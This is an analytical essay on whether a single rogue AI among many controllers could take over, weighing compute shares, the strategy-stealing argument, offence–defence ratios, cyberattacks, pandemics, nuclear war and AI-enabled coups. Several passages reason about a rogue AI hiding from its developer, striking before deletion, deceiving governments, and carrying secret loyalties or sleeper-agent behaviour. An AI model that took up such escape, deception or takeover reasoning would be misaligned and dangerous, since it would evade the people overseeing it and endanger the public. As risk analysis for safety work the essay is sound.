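Ten doublings are a ten-year lead if software doubles every year, but only a ten-month lead if it doubles every month.

This measure could be wrong in either direction. A thousand weak chess players can't combine to beat a grandmaster, so adding up weaker AIs may make them look stronger than they are. Adding them up also assumes that they work together. On the other hand, an AI that does research 64 times as effectively can't build factories or win over voters 64 times as fast, so the measure may overstate its advantage.

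### A thousandth of the controllers, an eighth of the compute

Real controllers are far from equal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15%. If the true share was 12.5%, the other figures follow:

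| Controller | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world AI compute | Doublings ahead needed to equal everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 12.5% | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 7.1% | 3.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| A controller with an equal thousandth | 14,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

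One of a thousand controllers can therefore have an eighth of the world's compute. The five developers together have about 44%, which leaves an average of at most 0.06% for each of the other 995. If every controller were equally likely to fail, a failure would nearly always involve less than a thousandth of the world's compute, but occasionally it would involve more than a tenth.

The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Google may have been ahead of OpenAI. They are also a year old, and the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record holder in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, nearly as many as Anthropic used in total eleven months earlier. (By electrical power, the largest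 site was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts against 946, in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).)

AI compute is divided just as unequally among countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of Colossus 2, although the site is probably one of the largest in China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An AI that took over every AI chip in China would still have far less compute than the American companies.

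Some developers may also have much better software than they have released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Most other controllers can use only public or open-weight models, so they have weaker AIs than the leaders, as well as fewer of them.

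Suppose, for illustration, that all five leading developers have internal software four times as effective as everyone else's. Their combined share of the world's strength, measured as above, would rise from 44% to 76%, and OpenAI's from 12.5% to 22%. So secret models make controllers more unequal, but they don't give any one developer a majority while the other leaders keep up.

### When the leading developer fails

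The claim about one failure in a thousand groups together two very different events. The leading developer could lose control of an AI that is already ahead and runs on more chips than any rival has, or a minor controller could lose control of an AI that starts behind.

A leader's AI might not need a very large improvement to overtake all the others. If it had an eighth of the compute, it would have to be about seven times as effective as the rest. If software became twice as effective every month, a lead of about twelve weeks would be enough, and a company could plausibly have that lead without its competitors knowing.

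But the AI can use all that compute only while its controller believes it is doing its job. Much of it is also busy with other work. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025, and customers would complain if service stopped. An AI that secretly used a thousandth of the developer's chips would have about 1,700 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.0125% of the world's compute, and would have to be 13 doublings ahead to equal everyone else.

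Companies other than the developer can also turn the chips off. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute. If the developer's staff could no longer cut off a rogue AI, a cloud company still could, as long as somebody told the company in time.

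So a failure at the leading developer is most dangerous if the AI stays hidden and gets the company to put its full resources into research that also serves the AI's own goals. If people discover it early, it loses most of its advantage within hours.

### When a minor controller fails

To match the others with a thousandth of their compute, an AI needs software that is ten doublings more efficient than theirs, but it starts behind them. If it is a year behind and the leaders' software efficiency doubles every six months, it first has to make up two doublings. In total, its software has to become about 4,000 times as efficient, assuming the leaders make no further progress. The whole AI industry took seven years, from 2019 to 2026, to make its software about 700 times as efficient.

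A minor controller's AI therefore can't overtake all the others through ordinary growth. It would have to steal a better model, take over a larger controller's chips, or find a form of attack that requires much less strength than defending against it.

A rogue AI might also collect more chips than anyone expects. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate of 660,000 is more than SpaceXAI was using at the time. This shows that a very large amount of compute can change hands without the authorities stopping it. But those chips went to many buyers over several years, whereas a rogue AI would have to bring them under its own control.

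Most failures would probably occur at minor controllers because there are so many of them. Even if people dealt easily with many such failures, they would learn little about how a failure at the leading developer would go.

### A sudden jump at one developer

Bengio accepts that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help people counter a rogue one, if they are of comparable intelligence. But in the scenario that worries him most, a better algorithm suddenly puts one developer's AI far ahead of the rest. The developer needs only existing hardware, so rivals get no warning from the construction of new data centres.

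The size of the jump a controller needs depends on how much compute it has. The 700-fold improvement over seven years works out at about 2.5 times a year. A leader with an eighth of the compute needs to become seven times as effective as the rest, so a single discovery would have to equal about two years of average progress, which would be extraordinary but not absurd. For a controller with a thousandth of the compute, the discovery would have to equal more than seven years of progress. That controller would also struggle to use it, since Bengio's scenario requires running the new algorithm on a very large scale. His scenario is therefore mainly a reason to worry about the leaders.

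The advantage would last only until others found the same algorithm, and ideas in AI spread quickly. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that spends extra time reasoning before it answers. The announcement, which included a graph of how the extra computing improved the results, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can pay to use.

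A rogue AI would have no reason to publish a graph or sell access to itself. If AIs did most of a company's research, few people would know its secrets, so fewer could leak them or take them to a new job. The controller might not even learn of a discovery. A discovery would be harder to hide if the AI needed a large training run to use it, because staff would normally test the new model and see how much better it was.

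Bengio's broader concern is how fast AI's intelligence grows. If it grows slowly enough, society has a chance to adapt and reduce the risks, but the danger of mishaps rises sharply if it grows too fast.

### Whether the majority can copy the rogue AI

One reason for optimism comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes do at least as well as an opponent by copying the opponent's strategy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano applied this to a world where an unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, and each is as good at gaining influence as the AI. No group then has any reason to do worse than the AI in the long run, so humans should keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

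The 99% is an average over possible outcomes. If the contest can have only one winner, the same symmetry gives the AI a 1% chance of taking everything. For one rogue AI among a thousand equal controllers, the chance would be 0.1%. That is much lower than the original claim suggests, but still high for an irreversible event.

The argument works only if the majority can do whatever the rogue AI does. Christiano's 99 groups therefore need AIs as capable as the rogue one, and they have to trust those AIs enough to act on advice they may not fully understand. The argument fails if the majority's AIs are weaker or secretly disloyal.

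People also have bodies, so a rogue AI could threaten to kill them, for instance with a disease, and they would have no equivalent threat to make in return. More generally, the symmetry argument assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. This assumption fails if an AI cares little about damage to the world, because it can then threaten to destroy things that everyone else values. The majority could not credibly make the same threat, because it would be threatening things it values itself.

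Another difference is that people spend most of their resources on living well now, while an AI might invest everything in gaining power later. This puts people at a serious disadvantage only if they keep consuming while the AI's investments grow for a long time. If people hold 99% of the resources and put only half of them into the contest, they still commit 49.5 times as much as an AI that commits the remaining 1%.

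The majority also can't copy a strategy it doesn't know about, and by the time it finds out, the AI may be using a different one. If both sides start with equally effective software and the majority has 99 times the compute, the AI overtakes it only after gaining a lead of 6.6 doublings in software effectiveness. That gives people more than six years to notice and catch up if the doublings are yearly, more than six months if they are monthly, and about 46 days if they are weekly. Even 46 days is longer than the ten days a company typically takes to detect an intrusion, but governments and companies would also have to agree on a response and carry it out.

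### Winning by numbers

A different argument for takeover doesn't require AI to be any cleverer than people. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can run an enormous number of copies on the same chips. In one set of assumptions from before today's models, training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the amount of computation used in training could run this many copies for a year:

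10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 310 million

This is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and run more copies, until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources. They could hire people to do physical work. If all the copies wanted to take power from humans, the argument goes, people would be in serious trouble even if no copy was better than a skilled professional.

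The numbers are smaller with current models. If a model with 5 trillion parameters needs 63 H100 chips, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could run about 28,000 instances of it. Each instance can run many agents at once. If each ran 100, there would be 2.8 million agents, about a hundredth of the number above.

For the one-in-a-thousand claim, the more important weakness is that this argument compares AIs with humans, on the assumption that the AIs people rely on for help have sided against them. If only one leading developer loses control of its AI, the rogue AI's copies also face other people's AIs. If the rogue AI had an eighth of the world's compute and was as efficient as the others, their copies would outnumber its copies seven to one. The numbers argument therefore supports a takeover by many AIs together much better than a takeover by one alone.

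Some sceptics also doubt that real AIs would be good at taking power. Developers train AIs on tasks that people can set and score, and nobody can let an AI practise taking over the world. A takeover plan would have many steps that the AI had never tried, against opponents who adapt. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in large numbers but wrote their plans where anyone at OpenAI could read them. If AIs get good at taking power only gradually, clumsy attempts should come first and alert people to the danger.

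The objection is persuasive for current models but may not hold for future ones. An AI could rehearse parts of a plan in simulations, and it could recover from failed steps if nobody noticed them. It would also only need to outperform its opponents, who have never defended the world against an AI. And an AI that knew its own weaknesses might wait, leaving its opponents no clumsy attempts to learn from.

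Managing millions of new workers is also difficult. Somebody has to divide up the work, and research results have to go through testing and manufacturing before they become products or weapons. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than human employees do, but they would still have to wait for factories.

### Outgrowing the world economy

Forethought has examined whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing faster than all the others, without attacking anyone. It describes its conclusions as speculative. Economies have mostly grown at a steady rate, which keeps their relative sizes constant. But Forethought argues that if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

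In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. With starting output Y₀ and a constant *k*, output after time *t* is:

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output. The larger bloc's share is 67% when its output has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold, and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

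The starting share of world output is crucial, because smaller economies can trade with each other and grow as one. The United States, with about 25% of world output, would fall behind a bloc of all other countries. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks whichever country leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

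No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. But if output doubled every year or faster, a country could recover quickly from even a threefold drop. Forethought considers the spread of technology a stronger objection. The leader has to make discoveries, while other countries can copy them, buy the leader's products and take them apart, or hire AI services to run their own factories. The leader could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, which its companies would resist because they want to sell abroad. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest if it made that effort, but is unsure whether any would.

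A leader could also use a temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could make its lead permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. It also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

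A single company is more like a rogue AI. Forethought imagines one that gains a monopoly on leading AI and then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor catches up. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company starts with $1 trillion and its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow at all. Forethought considered this outcome plausible but unlikely, and later judged it more likely because AI might already be far beyond human level by the time the company started to build.

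A rogue AI would have one advantage over such a company, because it would have no shareholders pressing it to sell its best technology. In most other ways it would be worse off. It couldn't openly own factories or defend itself in court, and a government that might hesitate to break up a profitable company would not hesitate to act against an AI that nobody controlled.

The formula also puts anyone who starts small at a disadvantage. If a rogue AI has 1% of the world's output and everyone else trades as a single bloc, the AI's share falls to about 0.1% by the time the bloc has grown tenfold. To outgrow the others, the AI would first need a majority, or rivals who refused to cooperate. An AI that couldn't outgrow them might still try to destroy what they have, which could take far fewer resources.

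## Whether attackers would beat defenders

A rogue AI that is weaker than all its opponents combined could still win if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. How large this advantage would have to be depends on how unequal the two sides are and on what the AI is trying to achieve.

### The offence–defence ratio

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, express the balance as a ratio. Write *D* for what the defender spends, and *A* for the least an attacker can spend and still expect a chosen level of success. The ratio is then:

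D / A

The higher the ratio of the defender's resources to those needed for a successful attack, the easier the attack. If a company spends $1 million on security and a $1,000 attack gets past it, the ratio is 1,000. On land, defenders have traditionally had the advantage. An old rule of thumb says an attacker needs three times the defender's forces at the point where it tries to break through, a ratio of one third.

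A rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's resources roughly breaks even at a ratio of 1,000. An AI with an eighth of the resources, about the leading developer's share of compute, would break even at a ratio of seven.

This assumes that both sides spend everything they have on the fight, but defenders normally have other things to spend on. If they put 1% of their resources into defence and the AI spends all of its 0.1% share on the attack, the AI breaks even at a ratio of only about ten. The defenders would spend far more once they knew they were under attack, so speed and secrecy would help the attacker a great deal.

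The ratio also depends on the goal. Cutting off a city's electricity for a day may take far fewer resources than governing the city. An AI could therefore have a ratio of 1,000 for causing damage and a ratio well below one for taking control.

History is only a limited guide. Some people argue that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made destruction much easier, yet no country has used one in war since 1945, partly for fear of retaliation. A rogue AI with copies in many places might have less to fear from retaliation.

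### Handicaps on the defending side

Byrnes gave several reasons to expect powerful, well-behaved AIs to fail as defenders. Destruction is often easier than protection, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AI enough to let it act. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought only extreme measures might work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a vast defence system after an AI catastrophe, or handing the defence to a friendly AI that people could not correct. He thought it unlikely that anyone would carry them out. The last measure would deliberately leave an AI without a controller, and people would have to hope that its goals were good.

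Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a July 2025 analysis by the Existential Risk Observatory, considers what a defending AI could legally do. A security company's AI can protect the company's clients, but it may not be allowed to break into someone else's server to delete a rogue copy. A police AI could have wider powers, but only after somebody breaks the law, and only within its own country. An army or secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. A rogue AI can ignore these limits and hack, steal and blackmail in any country. If it gained power by persuasion alone, the police might never have legal grounds to act.

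The controller of a dangerous AI can also obstruct defenders. A controller that recognizes it has lost control will probably welcome help, but one that doesn't believe it has may refuse to let outsiders near its machines.

The law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire people, speak to the public and get help from the authorities. A court order to a cloud company could shut down thousands of rogue copies at once, and a rogue AI has no equivalent tool. Governments could also give defending AIs more freedom, but that would be dangerous if one of them later turned out to be disloyal.

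Defenders have to know who or what is attacking before they can use such powers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the answer would shape the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a hostile country might retaliate against it while the AI continued its attack.

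Ordinary caution also slows defenders down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can do much with AI but can't use it in the same way attackers can. An attacker can let an AI try a thousand things and ignore the failures, but a hospital can't let an AI experiment like that on its network, because one bad change might switch off the intensive care unit.

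Defenders also want the world to stay habitable for people. A rogue AI doesn't need clean air or farmland, so it could use methods that human defenders would rule out.

### Defenders will have advanced AI too

A common objection to Bengio's account of rogue AI is that it pits a future AI against the humanity of 2023, even though people should have other AIs of similar ability to help them by the time anyone can build such an AI. If the objection is right, the outcome depends on whether defenders get that help before an attacker gets the means to attack.

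Attackers might not beat defenders. If defence needs less capable software than attack, there would be no period when attack was possible but defence was not. But if preventing a catastrophe takes AI software eight times as effective as causing one does, and software doubles in effectiveness every six months, attack would become possible three doublings, or 18 months, before defence.

Caution could widen the gap, because if the careful controllers agreed to stop at a capability level they considered safe and a careless one carried on, the careless one's AI could be the first to reach the level needed for defence. So the objection is a good reply to anyone who imagines a rogue AI facing only humans, but it doesn't show that the defenders would win.

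### The advantage of striking first

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a different reason to expect attackers to win. In Herd's scenario of many obedient, self-improving AIs, one controller tells its AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons. Herd thinks the first controller to do this will probably win.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would prefer peace. People usually play such games repeatedly and learn to cooperate because they can punish anyone who cheats. Herd's version is played only once because the loser can't play again.

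A reader replied that the same facts would help a responsible controller. If the first to act wins, a well-meaning group could act first and stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People in AI safety call this a *pivotal act*. If a pivotal act is too difficult, an attacker couldn't prevent new AIs from appearing and displacing it either.

Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people would put it off and someone with fewer scruples would act first. His answer may apply even better to a rogue AI, which need not have any scruples and has good reason to act before people find it. But he also came to think that the first groups with such AIs would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread.

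The reply shows that even if the first to attack wins, the worst actor won't necessarily be the winner, though a first strike is still a danger. Herd also relies on the attacker's ability to grow in secret. Other controllers can grow too, so the strategy-stealing argument applies here, at least if they find out in time what the attacker is doing.

The AI wouldn't need to outgrow the other controllers if it could disable them in a surprise attack. But defenders benefit from their numbers, because the attacker has to disable every rival that could stop it. If a strike has a 99% chance of disabling each of 999 rivals, and the outcomes are independent, about ten rivals survive on average and the chance of disabling them all is 0.004%. To have even odds of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.93% per rival.

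The attacker could still succeed in two ways. The rivals might all share a flaw that lets one attack disable them all, or the attacker might need to disable only the largest controllers. If a rogue AI at one of the five leading developers had to disable only the other four, a 99% chance of disabling each would give it a 96% chance of disabling all four. A thousand controllers would therefore provide much less protection if only a handful could organise a defence.

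*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI facing deletion or replacement within months might attack before it is ready, because a small chance of success is better than none.

### Finding flaws in software

In computer security, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders as both sides invest more. This is because defense can work like a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because the enemy can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective.

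Their model of hacking works similarly. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers have found and defenders haven't. A system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If defenders put in *D* units and the attacker puts in *A*, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

To expect one, the attacker needs N / (N − D) units of effort. With 10,000 flaws, the figures look like this:

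| Flaws the defenders have found | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | Offence–defence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 900 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 900 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 99 |
| 9,990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | No amount is enough | 0 |

In this example, an attacker with a thousandth of the defenders' effort can expect to find at least one zero-day as long as the defenders have found between about 11% and 89% of the flaws. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. The highest ratio of defenders' effort to attacker's effort at which the attacker can still expect a zero-day is a quarter of the number of flaws, so a weak attacker has better prospects against software with more flaws.

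The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders. A rogue AI much more capable than the defenders' tools might still find flaws that those tools miss. The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers add whenever they write software. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would clearly have the advantage in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

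### What happened in 2026

Defenders found more security flaws in 2026 than in 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher said that searching with AI accounted for most of what the company was seeing.

Attackers used few of these flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws with new evidence of real attacks was about 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had used 14. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes another VulnCheck researcher, who thought leading AI models were, for now, more likely to help defenders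 than attackers.

The number of flaws used in attacks can still rise while the percentage falls, though. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 flaws used by attackers in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. (Google's counts are lower than VulnCheck's because they measure different things.) Google attributed the increase mainly to attackers using known flaws sooner, rather than to a surge in zero-days. Attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw and helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. By VulnCheck's figures, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

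Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them. When VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) came out, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published entries in the public catalogue. By 9 November, 442 published entries were credited to Anthropic. Some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and publication isn't quite the same as a fix. But developers usually publish a flaw when they have a fix, so thousands of the findings were probably still unfixed.

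Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out that delay because it treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. But if defenders have found 99% of the flaws and fixed only half of those, the attacker needs about two units of effort to find a usable flaw, instead of the 100 needed if defenders had fixed every flaw they found. An attacker who steals the list of unfixed flaws hardly needs to search at all.

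The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The agency believed good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is mostly about people using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to better ones, whereas a rogue AI could be a leading model with its safeguards gone. The NCSC has not treated the matter as settled. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in leading models changes the risk for every organisation, and *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

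The figures also describe the average target. An AI that wants spare computers can choose organisations that ignore good security practice, and there will always be some. It would have to get past much better defences to shut down or take over the leading developers. So the evidence from 2026 makes it plausible that a rogue AI could get a foothold and do a lot of damage, but gives little reason to think it could beat its strongest opponents by hacking alone.

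### Biological weapons and nuclear war

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, defences in other domains don't matter. For example, secure computers would not protect anyone from a disease. The paper calls this the single domain theorem, although the premise that winning in one domain is enough for takeover already contains most of the conclusion.

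Defenders can use several imperfect layers of protection in each domain. Four layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through 0.16%, if they fail independently. An attacker who made one attempt in each of five domains with this protection would have about a 0.8% chance of getting through somewhere. But the weakest domain largely determines the risk. If one domain had only a single such layer, the attacker's chance would rise to about 20%.

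People usually cite biological weapons as the area where defense is weakest. A disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to notice it, develop a treatment and get the treatment to everyone. But the attacker first needs laboratories and people or robots to work in them, which gives defenders a chance to stop the attack before the disease spreads.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes his team's study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. It judged engineered pandemics a plausible route to extinction, though the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Even a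 disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war was a less plausible route to extinction, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They thought an AI could in principle cause extinction through extreme climate change, but it would have to run a huge industrial operation without international monitors noticing.

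Whether an attack leads to takeover depends on whether it destroys the defenders' ability to respond, and a nuclear war could do that while leaving billions of people alive. By Herd's account, Byrnes's argument centres on a rogue AI that starts a full nuclear exchange before society has had time to strengthen its defences. The AI might not need to control any weapons if it could deceive governments into using them. Herd finds this less likely because he expects the first controllers to keep their AIs obedient and to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

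More spending may not help much against nuclear weapons. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, defenders eventually win because attackers can't keep using a flaw once defenders know about it. The two researchers doubted that missile defence meets the conditions for defenders to gain the advantage in this way. People therefore rely mainly on preventing a launch, which means keeping AI out of the decision and making sure leaders can check a warning before acting on it.

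### Damage without conquest

An attack that kills millions of people doesn't necessarily give the attacker power over the survivors. Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective, control over the physical systems needed, the ability to get human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thought this would be immensely difficult to do in practice, though somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

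Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that this puts the steps in the wrong order. An AI that already controlled the world could kill people with simple methods, as human governments have done, and take as long as it wanted. Extinction would then be a possible result of takeover rather than the means of achieving it. This is a good reply to the idea that scattered survivors would keep humanity safe, but it assumes the AI has already won the contest that step 5 is about.

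To win, an AI has to avoid destroying what it needs to run. Today's AIs depend on chips from human factories and electricity from power stations that people operate, repair and supply with fuel. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could shut down both. An AI that destroyed human industry in 2026 would probably stop running within weeks or months, when the power failed. To survive, an AI would therefore have to keep the people who run this industry alive and working. It would have to deceive, pay or threaten them, and any of them might refuse or expose it.

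This dependence protects people only from an AI that plans ahead and cares about surviving. An AI that was only trying to complete a task, as the models in the 2026 incidents were, might cause a disaster without considering its own power supply. The result could be terrible for humans, but the AI wouldn't be in charge afterwards. An AI could also threaten a disaster it didn't intend to survive. That might get people to leave it alone, though probably not to obey it for ever.

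Automated production would remove this dependence. Herd's scenario relies on robotic factories that can build more factories, and he points to rapid progress in robotics. But no group of factories can yet make all its own machines, chips and power equipment without human workers. An AI would need to automate nearly all of the supply chain, including mines, chemical plants, precision tools and chip factories. If it had $1 billion of fully automated industry, that industry would have to double ten times to reach $1 trillion. This would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month.

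The AI might not need a complete industry at first. If it had its own power supply and 5% of its chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), half of them would still work after about 13 years. A stockpile of chips and a few robots to maintain solar panels might be enough to keep it running while it built the rest of the industry, provided nobody was left who could stop it.

An AI would find it hard to build all this in secret, because robots, solar panels and mines are much easier to spot than a copy of a model on a rented server. It might instead build them openly, by running factories for people who believed it was working for them. Businesses have good reasons to automate their factories anyway, so they could end the AI's dependence on human workers without intending to help it.

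## Whether to have fewer controllers or stronger defences among many

If one failure among many controllers could lead to AI takeover, one response is to have fewer controllers. Another is to accept that some will fail and make sure the rest can deal with it. These responses conflict because removing a controller that might lose control of its AI also removes a potential defender against AIs that others lose control of.

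### The case for few controllers

A failure somewhere is far less likely with five controllers than with a thousand. A small group is also easier to hold to strict standards. A regulator with 100 inspectors could put 20 in each of five companies, but if there were a thousand companies, it would have one inspector for every ten companies.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, a merger of all the leading Western projects. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. It would also give thieves fewer security systems to attack. But it would be a more tempting target, and China might speed up its own work in response. A merger would also end some useful competition, since rival companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

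Bengio wants international organisations that serve humanity's welfare to control the most powerful AI, rather than one company or country. He compares superhuman AI to nuclear technology, guns and planes, which societies don't let everyone build or use. A broad group of stakeholders would govern the AI, and a committee would decide what to ask a new system in its first tests. These limits would apply only to systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Systems shown to be safe could spread widely and help defend against rogue AIs.

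That exception addresses part of the worry about losing defenders, but it depends on a reliable way to show that a superhuman AI is safe, which nobody has yet. Governments would also have to give up direct control of a technology with great military value. Bengio accepts that restricting access would slow progress, and thinks this may be good.

### Concentrated AI and seizures of power

With few controllers, a rogue AI faces fewer defenders. The controllers could also use their own AI to take power. A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting leaders replace those people with AIs that obey only the leaders.

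The AIs' loyalty could also be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and eventually the army buys AI systems that have it. Controlling part of the army might be enough for a coup, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

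A third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project has the most advanced AI. Rival projects would have the skills to expose a secret loyalty, and they could use comparable AIs to oppose a coup. But the risk remains serious even with several projects.

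A coup by people whose AI obeys them is not a loss of control, but it could lead to one. If the plotters rely on AIs that only pretend to be loyal, the coup could succeed and the AIs could later take power from the plotters.

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project could have strong checks and balances, but its leaders could drop them once they were powerful enough. Competing companies have a more lasting reason to share their AI with the public, because they lose customers if they don't. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, suggests that having several projects would remove much of the concern. The danger of a coup is therefore a much better argument against having one controller than against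 having five.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears that AI could kill everyone, but also that giving all the power to one organisation to prevent this would create a world government that nobody could escape. In an online exchange about his view, one participant proposed a balance of power among about 100 AIs, held by governments, companies and rich individuals. Under this proposal, if one AI tried to destroy the others, the rest would stop it.

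Another participant expected such a balance to last only a few years, because weapons might favour the attacker and a controller could hide its role in an attack or make two rivals blame each other. But he came to take Buterin's fear more seriously, because the people who most want power tend to get it. Even if a democracy controlled the AI, the democracy would have to fail only once for a dictator to gain power that might last for ever. The at-least-one problem therefore applies to political failures as well as technical ones.

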